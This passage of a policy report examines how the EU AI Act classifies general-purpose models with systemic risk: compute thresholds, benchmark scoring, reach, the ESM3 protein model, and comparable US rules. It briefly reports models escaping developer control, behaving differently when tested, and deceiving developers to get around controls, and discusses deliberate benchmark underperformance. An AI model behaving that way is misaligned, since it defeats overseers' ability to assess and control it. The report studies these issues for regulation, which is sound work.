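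The Commission chose a relative figure because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. A fixed figure would have burdened people who modify large models more than those who modify small ones.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 if it doesn't. This fallback can be much stricter. If the original took 5×10^26 FLOP, a third of that is 1.7×10^26, fifty times the fallback, so a company planning a large modification has good reason to look for an estimate.

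A company whose changes to an ordinary general-purpose model exceed the threshold has limited duties, and its documentation need cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Article 55. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

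Few modifications today use close to a third of the original model's training compute, as the Commission acknowledges. DeepSeek's R1 shows how much a modification below that threshold can change a model. DeepSeek made R1 by training its earlier model V3 further in reasoning. If this post-training took 20% of the total compute, it took about a quarter of the compute used to train V3. If another company had done the same work, the criterion would not have made it a provider, even though it would have turned an ordinary chatbot model into one of the best reasoning models of its time.

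Training away a model's safeguards takes far less compute than that, and it can raise the risk more than extensive extra training on material such as legal documents. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a small modification as a significant change in systemic risk. A company that checked only its compute might therefore learn too late that it was a provider.

### How the link to capability has weakened

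Developers keep getting more capability from the same compute through better data, designs and training methods. A model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP today is considerably more capable than one trained with that amount when legislators settled on the threshold in 2023, but both fall below it.

Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's performance on a narrow task with little extra compute. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, a model once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. In experiments from 2023 that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Both fell short of 80%, and small models seem to reason less flexibly outside the subject they trained on. They are still a concern because someone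 who wants to misuse a model may need it to be good at only one thing.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can improve a model's performance as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At a factor of 5, a model trained with 2×10^24 FLOP could perform like one at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use extra compute each time they answer, and this does not count toward the threshold. They produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and they generally do better when they have more time for this. A user who pays for ten times as much of this compute may get a noticeably more capable model with the same training compute. The cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has also fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI.

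When developers disclose little about a model, Epoch AI infers its training compute from benchmark scores. It doesn't use this method for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because reasoning models may follow a different relationship between compute and scores. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that do unusually well for their declared compute, but for the same reason, this check would make an honest provider with a good reasoning model look suspicious.

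The most capable models are still likely to be among those trained with the most compute. Companies have mostly used efficiency gains to build better large models instead of cheaper ones. Davidson (2026) also explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements do little for small models and help more as training compute grows. But it has become less safe to assume that every model below a fixed compute threshold is harmless.

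### A first filter

Heim and Koessler anticipated much of this criticism. In their view, a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter, to make sure that regulators know about potentially dangerous models and that the companies building them spend enough on understanding the risks. Evaluations of the model itself should then determine what a company must do to reduce those risks. A regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, provided the company can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

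The AI Act mostly uses training compute as an initial filter. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it, and the results determine which mitigations the model needs. But a company whose model is caught by mistake must still take on the extra duties at once, even if it objects.

The reply also works better for models above the threshold than for those below it. Later scrutiny can correct the mistake of including a harmless model, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may never get that scrutiny, since its provider has no duty to notify anyone or to run the adversarial tests that would reveal the danger. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose serious risks and leave part of that problem to other laws. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate such a model, but only if it notices the model first.

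Erben and colleagues advise regulators to use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability, which gets harder as algorithms improve. This approach suits the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities and the AI Office's limited staff. But a ranking is an arbitrary measure of danger. If 30 models can give the same help with a cyber attack, a cutoff at 20 would leave out 10 that are equally dangerous.

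### Technological neutrality

European legislation is usually meant to be technologically neutral, regulating what a product does without favouring one way of building it. A compute threshold can conflict with that aim, because two models with identical abilities can fall on different sides of the line if one developer merged two models and the other distilled a larger one.

Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds push developers toward techniques that use less compute, or whose compute doesn't count. This could discourage research into methods that need a lot of compute now but might bring benefits later. Each new rule about what to include gives developers another incentive to design around it, so Erben and colleagues expect the meaning of "cumulative compute" to need frequent reassessment.

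Frequent reassessment can also disrupt companies' plans. A company might plan a model around a technique that doesn't count toward training compute, and the Commission might change the list between the start of training and the release. The company would then have to carry out a systemic-risk assessment it hadn't planned or budgeted for.

The pressure depends on how close a company is to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A developer planning a run of 5×10^26 FLOP cannot get below it with clever accounting and still build the model it wants, but a developer at 1.2×10^25 might well manage it and would probably give up little capability. The distortion therefore mainly affects models near the threshold, which are now far below the frontier.

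### How many models exceed the threshold

The most careful public list comes from Epoch AI, which identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. The list stops in mid-2025, so the current number must be higher. It includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 as well as language models, and it does not count fine-tuned versions of the same model separately.

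The number is uncertain even for that period. Epoch rates its estimates as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models, low-precision for 14 and speculative for 10, and it gives no figure for 8 of the speculative ones. Epoch tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5×10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9×10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

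About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, according to Our World in Data, which publishes charts of the data. The available figures have wide margins of error. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that a "confident" estimate can be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31, and that Epoch expects one estimate in ten to be off by more than that. Outsiders can tell that a frontier model is over 10^25, but only the provider can know whether a model near that threshold exceeds it.

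When legislators negotiated the Act, the leading model was GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold. In December 2026, the highest estimate in the database was about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, or about 94 times the threshold, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September.

### Whether to move the threshold

Article 51(3), as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires the European Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the thresholds as technology evolves. The Commission's guidelines mention two such developments, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies, including smaller ones, will exceed it.

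Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A regulator that wanted to catch every model above a certain level of ability would have to lower it over time. The Act's standard is relative, which suggests raising it. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP because they think 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. Of the 25 models with a figure in Epoch's mid-2025 list, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10^26.

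Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The uncertainty is large, with alternative scenarios giving 10 and 80 for 2027. If the median is about right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover more models by the start of 2027 than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on.

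Erben and colleagues also suggest linking the threshold to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. Based on the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the threshold would now be 9.4×10^25 FLOP. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, and at that rate the linked threshold would rise tenfold roughly every 19 months. Companies would find a moving threshold harder to plan around than a fixed one. It would also depend on an outside estimate of one company's undisclosed training compute, unless the AI Office used the figures that providers report to it. Their other suggestion, a review by the regulator twice a year, would avoid that problem but take more work.

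LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February, citing an internal note, that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. In an April comment for the news service MLex, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The threshold was still the same in late July, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

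Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would mean that the presumption no longer covered Llama 3.1 405B or most of the other models on Epoch's list. Some of those models are free to download, and people will go on using and modifying them for years. A provider whose model fell between the old and new thresholds would no longer have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute. The model would still be in the class if its capabilities matched those of the leading models, but somebody would have to show this from its performance.

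## Benchmarks, reach and designation by the Commission

Training compute creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and it can be wrong in either direction. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk, and a provider whose model used more can try to show that it doesn't belong in the class. Both require evidence of what the model can do or how widely people use it.

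### The Annex XIII criteria

*Annex XIII* of the Act lists the criteria that the Commission must take into account when it considers a designation:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- the training compute, or indications of it such as cost, training time or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each
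- benchmarks and other evaluations of capabilities, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach
- the number of registered end-users

Only the criterion on market impact has a numerical threshold. The law presumes a high impact once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. That presumption covers only market impact, not systemic risk, so the Commission must still weigh the other criteria, and the annex doesn't set out how.

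Parameters, data and compute measure the size of the training effort, so a model below the compute threshold will rarely stand out on them. Designating such a model would normally have to be based on evaluations, reach or an unusual type of output. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can also change the annex by delegated act, under *Article 52* (European Commission copy).

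### Designation and qualified alerts

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the scientific panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact point at the provider. The Commission can then request documents, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures, and it can choose whether to designate the model.

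The panel has 60 members, and an alert needs a simple majority. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets members start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office. Getting evidence is harder, because a request for a provider's internal information needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can refuse it. A panel that suspects a little-known model may therefore have to make its case from public tests.

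Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025, during the year before its own enforcement powers began. But it didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of those twelve months.

The panel has since helped the AI Office write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped their developers' control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes this work and the panel's plans but mentions no qualified alert or designation. This doesn't prove that there have been none, because it is only a short news item. A designation should appear in the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish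 and keep up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### Turning benchmarks into one score

Article 51 calls for benchmarks without naming any. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts on how to apply Chapter V, including the compute study by Erben and colleagues. Another of the six, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), sets out a test that a regulator could run. The proposal does not represent the Commission's views.

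The regulator would start by choosing benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues want them to be public, widely accepted, varied and cheap, with a rough limit of $1,000 and three days of one person's work. They also exclude saturated benchmarks, on which the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. They suggest six benchmarks, and ran four of them on 33 models in early 2025 to demonstrate the method.

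| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Best score in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions with ten options | 81% |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer questions that can take an expert over half an hour | 72% |
| MATH-level-5 | Solve the hardest problems in a set of maths questions | 95% |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Fix faults in real software | Not run |
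| MLE-Bench (reduced version) | Carry out machine-learning engineering | Not run |

The next step is to combine the scores using principal components analysis, a standard statistical method. The scores are first standardised, by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered results doesn't dominate. Each model can then be plotted as a point on a chart with one axis for each benchmark. Models that are good at science questions also tend to be good at programming, so the points form a long, narrow cloud. The method finds the line along which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component, and a model's position along that line is its overall score.

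The analysis in the demonstration produced multipliers of 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. To get a model's overall score, the regulator would write each result as a fraction, multiply it by that benchmark's multiplier, add the four products and subtract 5.25.

The multipliers differ mostly because the benchmarks' spreads differ. After standardisation, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the total weight. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore also offer a plain average, which would be easier to explain to a company or a court.

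The first component accounted for 69% of the variation among the 33 models. The variation it discards includes cases where a model is much better at one thing than its general ability suggests. That loss is acceptable when ranking models by overall ability, but it is more of a problem for a law about systemic risk, because a model with average general ability and exceptional hacking ability would get an average score.

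### Setting the cut-off

The regulator then picks a reference model that it considers just capable enough to be in the class, and that model's score becomes the cut-off. In an invented example with five models and two tests, the science test has an average score of 60 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. The coding test has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20.

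| Invented model | Science | Coding | Standardised results | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 80 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.12 |
| B | 65 | 40 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.00 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0.0 and 0.5 | 0.35 |
| D | 55 | 50 | −0.5 and 0.0 | −0.35 |
| E | 45 | 20 | −1.5 and −1.5 | −2.12 |

When two standardised tests rise and fall together, the longest line always runs diagonally, so the overall score is the sum of the two standardised results multiplied by 0.71. If the regulator chooses C as the reference model, the class includes A and C but not B, even though B is better than C at science. A new model F that scores 70 in science and 46 in coding has standardised results of 1.0 and −0.2, which give it an overall score of 0.57 and place it in the class.

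The calculation ranks models, but it can't determine the cutoff for "the most advanced" ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the regulator. They used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, only to illustrate a cutoff, and wrote that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic.

Even so, the results show how differently benchmarks and compute can classify models. With GPT-4o as the cut-off, nine of the 33 models qualify. One is Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 1.11 but took 7.9×10^24 FLOP to train, below the legal threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than five times as large, scored 0.52 and would not qualify, although its training compute was almost four times the threshold.

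### How reliable the score is

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking changed when they left out benchmarks. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Leaving out any one benchmark gave values of 0.91 to 0.93, and leaving out two gave 0.80 to 0.88. A value of 0.91 means that between 4% and 5% of all pairs of models swapped order. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but call this analysis preliminary.

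A stable ranking is less reassuring for models close to the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just under GPT-4o, and an improvement of 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap. That small difference would determine whether the provider had to meet all the duties in Article 55.

Mistakes in running the tests can do more damage. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. A regulator that accepted this result would have left the model out of the class by accident. The results also give Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, a slightly higher maths score than OpenAI's o1-preview, which can't be right. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a few missing results statistically, which may explain the error. They present the data as a proof of concept with known failures, and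 a real test would need far more checking.

Letting weak models skip most of the tests could save money. In the illustrative version, testing stops for a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, or below 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive programming and engineering tests. This works well for models that are weak at everything, but it would stop a specialist programming model before it reached the tests it was good at.

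### Saturation and the six-month review

Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval had plausibly stopped distinguishing between frontier models by May 2025, and that MMLU-Pro might be close to saturation. The leading models of December 2026 are much stronger. A model from January 2025 already scored 95% or more on HumanEval and MATH-level-5, so those two benchmarks can hardly distinguish between today's leading models. Scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond probably can't rise much further either.

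The two agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to work through a longer task, initially left more room for improvement. But *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, this length would have grown almost ninefold between February 2025 and December 2026, while the benchmark tasks stayed the same.

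A saturated benchmark, one that every frontier model passes, can still show that another model is far behind, which is enough for the early screening steps. But it can't show which of several strong models match the most capable ones.

The one-point definition of saturation can fail when some of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, because the best models may then never get within a point of 100%, and a useless benchmark would stay in the set. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the maximum in such cases.

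The proposal recommends reviewing the benchmarks, the cut-off and the test instructions every six months. If the Commission had adopted it when it was published, two reviews would have been due by now. Each review would probably raise the cut-off, so a company planning a model a year ahead would have no fixed score to plan for.

### Deliberate underperformance

A provider that wants to avoid Article 55 has a reason to make its model score badly on benchmarks. In the invented example, model F's developer could take it out of the systemic-risk class by lowering its coding result from 46 to 38, which reduces its overall score to 0.28.

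A provider could deliberately lower its model's score by training the model to give wrong answers or by running the test badly, for example with poor tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest several defences. Providers would have to follow exact instructions, with fixed settings and in most cases an average of three runs, and could not train the model on the test questions, whether to raise or lower its score. The regulator could keep some questions secret and look for suspicious patterns in the results, and whistleblowers could report cheating. If the regulator got substantially better results with the method the provider claimed to have used, the regulator's results would count.

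They also expect reputation to help, because a low score makes a model look bad to customers. This should work for a company that sells its model on published benchmarks. It works less well if customers care about something the benchmarks don't measure, or if the provider advertises high scores from an expensive setup while reporting lower ones from the standard setup. Another problem is that a model may behave differently when tested, and its provider may not know.

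All this assumes that the AI Office can rerun the tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders on this problem. According to the letter, the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to verify compute figures and evaluation results.

### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

General ability is an indirect measure of danger. Vanschoren proposes a second trigger that would count demonstrated harmful tendencies towards classification, alongside capability. It is meant to cover models that are less capable overall than frontier models but would still help with a cyber attack or deceive their users.

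Some of the necessary tests exist. The industry consortium MLCommons runs AILuminate, which tests how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal content in 12 hazard categories. Many models fail more than 10% of the time. Meta's CyberSecEval covers cyber attacks and related weaknesses. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one AI tries to persuade another to hand over money. Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity tests fairly mature, but thinks those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Vanschoren also warns that many safety benchmarks are narrow or rely on model-written questions, which can be unreliable.

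Full safety testing is expensive, so Vanschoren suggests two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes a set of general capability benchmarks, such as the one Hobbhahn and colleagues describe, plus some inexpensive tests for manipulation and loss of control.
2. Models that pass the capability threshold, or that developers intend for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, take targeted tests on weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation.

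This saves money but undermines the purpose of the second trigger. A model with mediocre general abilities but unusual knowledge of biology would stop at the first tier and never be given the biology test that could have revealed the problem, unless it raised a warning about manipulation or loss of control, or its developer intended it for a sensitive field.

It is also unclear what a failed safety test proves. A weak model may agree to explain how to build a weapon but get the chemistry wrong. A stronger model may refuse, yet be far more useful to anyone who removed its safeguards. A test of refusals would rank the weak model as more dangerous. Designation requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the leading models, so the Commission would need tests of what a model can do when it complies. Vanschoren accepts that fixed tests can miss unexpected failures and that skilled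 attackers may get around them, and he considers red teaming by human experts indispensable.

### Reach

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue for counting a model's users because biases that hardly matter in one conversation can add up over millions. A chatbot that always argued against regulating AI, for example, might gradually shift public opinion, even if the model weren't advanced. They concede that reach alone probably can't cause a catastrophe, but they think this kind of harm is almost certainly happening already.

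They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, but someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote does not, because otherwise practically everyone online would count for every major model. Each month, organisations that offer a model would report three figures for it:

- registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests
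- for services without registration, internet addresses that did so
- customers who did so through a programming interface, which connects the model to other software

The last figure can be far too low, because one customer may run an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues would therefore have the app's operator report too. They expect the effect of counting some people twice to be negligible. They reject download counts, social media mentions and news coverage, which measure popularity rather than use. They also reject surveys, because most people know they use ChatGPT but not which model is behind it.

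Only organisations with thousands of users or more would have to report, and Röttger and colleagues expect there to be hundreds of these organisations. Reach would count towards systemic risk only at a much higher level, perhaps millions of users. The researchers can't be more exact because nobody has collected the data, so they suggest starting the reports several months before setting the thresholds.

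Collecting these figures would raise a legal difficulty. Röttger and colleagues use "provider" for anyone who makes a model available, including a company that hosts other developers' models. The Act defines the term more narrowly, and they leave open whether the Commission could demand monthly figures from companies that don't meet that definition.

Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market because of its reach. This suggests that reach alone is enough. But Article 3(65) requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and an old chatbot with ten million users may have no such capabilities. The article takes precedence over the recital, so a designation based only on reach would be open to legal challenge.

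A reach criterion also faces practical objections, several of which Röttger and colleagues raise themselves. It would cover more companies, might distract from the most dangerous capabilities and would require the AI Office to build expertise in bias as well as security. Governments that see bias as a political question might object. Two of the duties, red teaming and protecting the model from theft, would do little about bias. Most of the others would still help, because a provider can assess and report on bias as it would on any other risk.

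### The test case of ESM3

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that its developer, EvolutionaryScale, should have to assess the risk that someone could use ESM3 to help make biological weapons. The paper concludes that the Act doesn't currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way.

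The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the model must be general-purpose. ESM3 produces proteins, so it doesn't appear to meet the guidelines' "generate language" criterion. The Commission chose that criterion because it considers that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model.

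Qureshi and colleagues find some support for a broader reading in Recital 98, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained in a certain way on a large amount of data, should count as general. ESM3 also performs several different tasks, although all of them concern proteins. Against the broader reading, Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as its examples. Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences is weaker support than it seems, because it could simply refer to language models that can also read genetic data.

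The "generate language" criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that ESM3 is general-purpose. It would then have to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may be among the best models for protein design, but it can't answer the questions on MMLU-Pro. The Commission would therefore need a standard for biology, and Annex XIII seems to allow for one because it refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output.

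Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07×10^24 FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download, but the figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion. The Commission approximates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. With the 771 billion tokens the paper reports, one pass through the data would take the smallest model about 6.5×10^21 FLOP. It would have needed about 165 passes to reach the stated figure, compared with about 2.4 for the largest model.

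This weakens the argument that even the smallest version is well over the 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models. That version would need more than 15 passes through the data to reach 10^23 FLOP. The open version may therefore fail the compute part of the criterion as well as the language part. The largest version meets the compute part, but users can access it only through the developer's own service, which filters requests.

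The evidence of danger is also thin. Qureshi and colleagues based their risk ratings on the model's documentation and their own judgement, without experiments, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much such tools add to the risk. They would prefer the Commission to designate ESM3 and then revise its guidelines to cover models with wide-ranging abilities within one field. They also consider an amendment that would let the Commission designate models that aren't general-purpose at all, which would be more robust but slower. Designation now would come too late to restrict access to the open version, because people already have copies.

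### Arguing a model out of the class

When a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP contests its classification under Article 52(2), the provider's arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and based on the model's specific characteristics. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the burden of proof is on the provider. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

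Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision and no rules for the waiting period. The guidelines keep the extra duties in force during that time, so a provider with a strong argument may have to pay for tests that turn out to be unnecessary. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider can't request reassessment under Article 52(5), which is only for models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII.

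*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider has to argue from the model's capabilities. Benchmarks are the obvious evidence. In early 2025, Meta could have pointed out that Llama 3.1 405B scored well below GPT-4o despite the compute used to train it. The argument is harder for a video generator trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because written benchmarks don't apply to it. Its provider could say that it has no general reasoning ability, but the Commission might reply that the Act lists large-scale disinformation as an example of systemic risk.

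The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as an argument, so red-team results that show only that nobody bypassed them don't help a provider's case either. If a red team switched the safeguards off and still got no useful help with a task such as a cyber attack, it would have tested the model's capabilities, and Article 52 doesn't prevent a provider from submitting that result.

Such a result would be more convincing if the same team, with the same tools and the same amount of time, had got a leading model to carry out the attack. Few providers could arrange this, because they would need a competitor's model with its safeguards off. They could use an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, but the best open models are some months behind the frontier, so the comparison would not be with "the most advanced" models.

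## Thresholds and testing duties in the United States and South Korea

Most American and South Korean rules start at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. They differ more in what a company above that threshold must do. Some require it to give test results to the government, while others require it to publish a safety plan and follow it, whatever tests the plan includes.

### Executive Order 14110

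President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. It used compute as a temporary criterion until the Commerce Department set technical ones. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the order as the inspiration for the compute thresholds in later US bills.

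Under the lower threshold, nobody had to decide whether the protein model ESM3 is general-purpose, which is a difficulty in the EU. ESM3's largest version was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

Developers had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected their models' parameters, and the results of their red teaming. The law firm Linklaters describes the order as imposing both testing and reporting requirements, but until official testing guidance existed, the red-teaming requirement covered only tests that developers had run on subjects such as biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it.

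### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill on frontier models in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the earlier bill set stringent standards based on model size without adequately considering whether the systems were used in high-risk settings.

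*California SB 53* (2025), available in full from AGORA, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

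When a smaller frontier developer releases a model, it has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

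SB 53 doesn't mention red teaming or set a minimum standard for any test. A test is compulsory only if the developer promises it in its framework. A company that promises three months of outside red teaming and delivers two breaks the law, even though it tested for longer than a company that promised two weeks and complied. This gives developers a reason to promise little, although customers, journalists and rivals can read the published frameworks and see what was promised.

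The act defines catastrophic risk much more narrowly than the EU defines systemic risk. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition therefore excludes a biased hiring tool, no matter how many applicants it affects.

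Information that people can already find in a similar form doesn't count either, unless the only source is another foundation model. A tester who got weapons instructions from a model would therefore need to compare them with what people can find through a web search or in a library. In the EU, the comparison is with a less advanced model.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses but hasn't released. It is disputed whether EU law does. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around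 controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Developers don't have to report such deception if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, one maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the act but don't face this fine for ignoring them.

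*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. Its recommendations go to the legislature and don't change the threshold by themselves.

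### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, so no developer has had to comply yet. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments define large developers by revenue instead of compute, so older summaries of the act can mislead. The revenue threshold is $500 million, as in California.

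The remaining duties are also close to California's. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the act mostly lets them choose their tests. New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's financial regulator also has broad powers to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The regulator might use those powers to ask for more detail about tests than California does.

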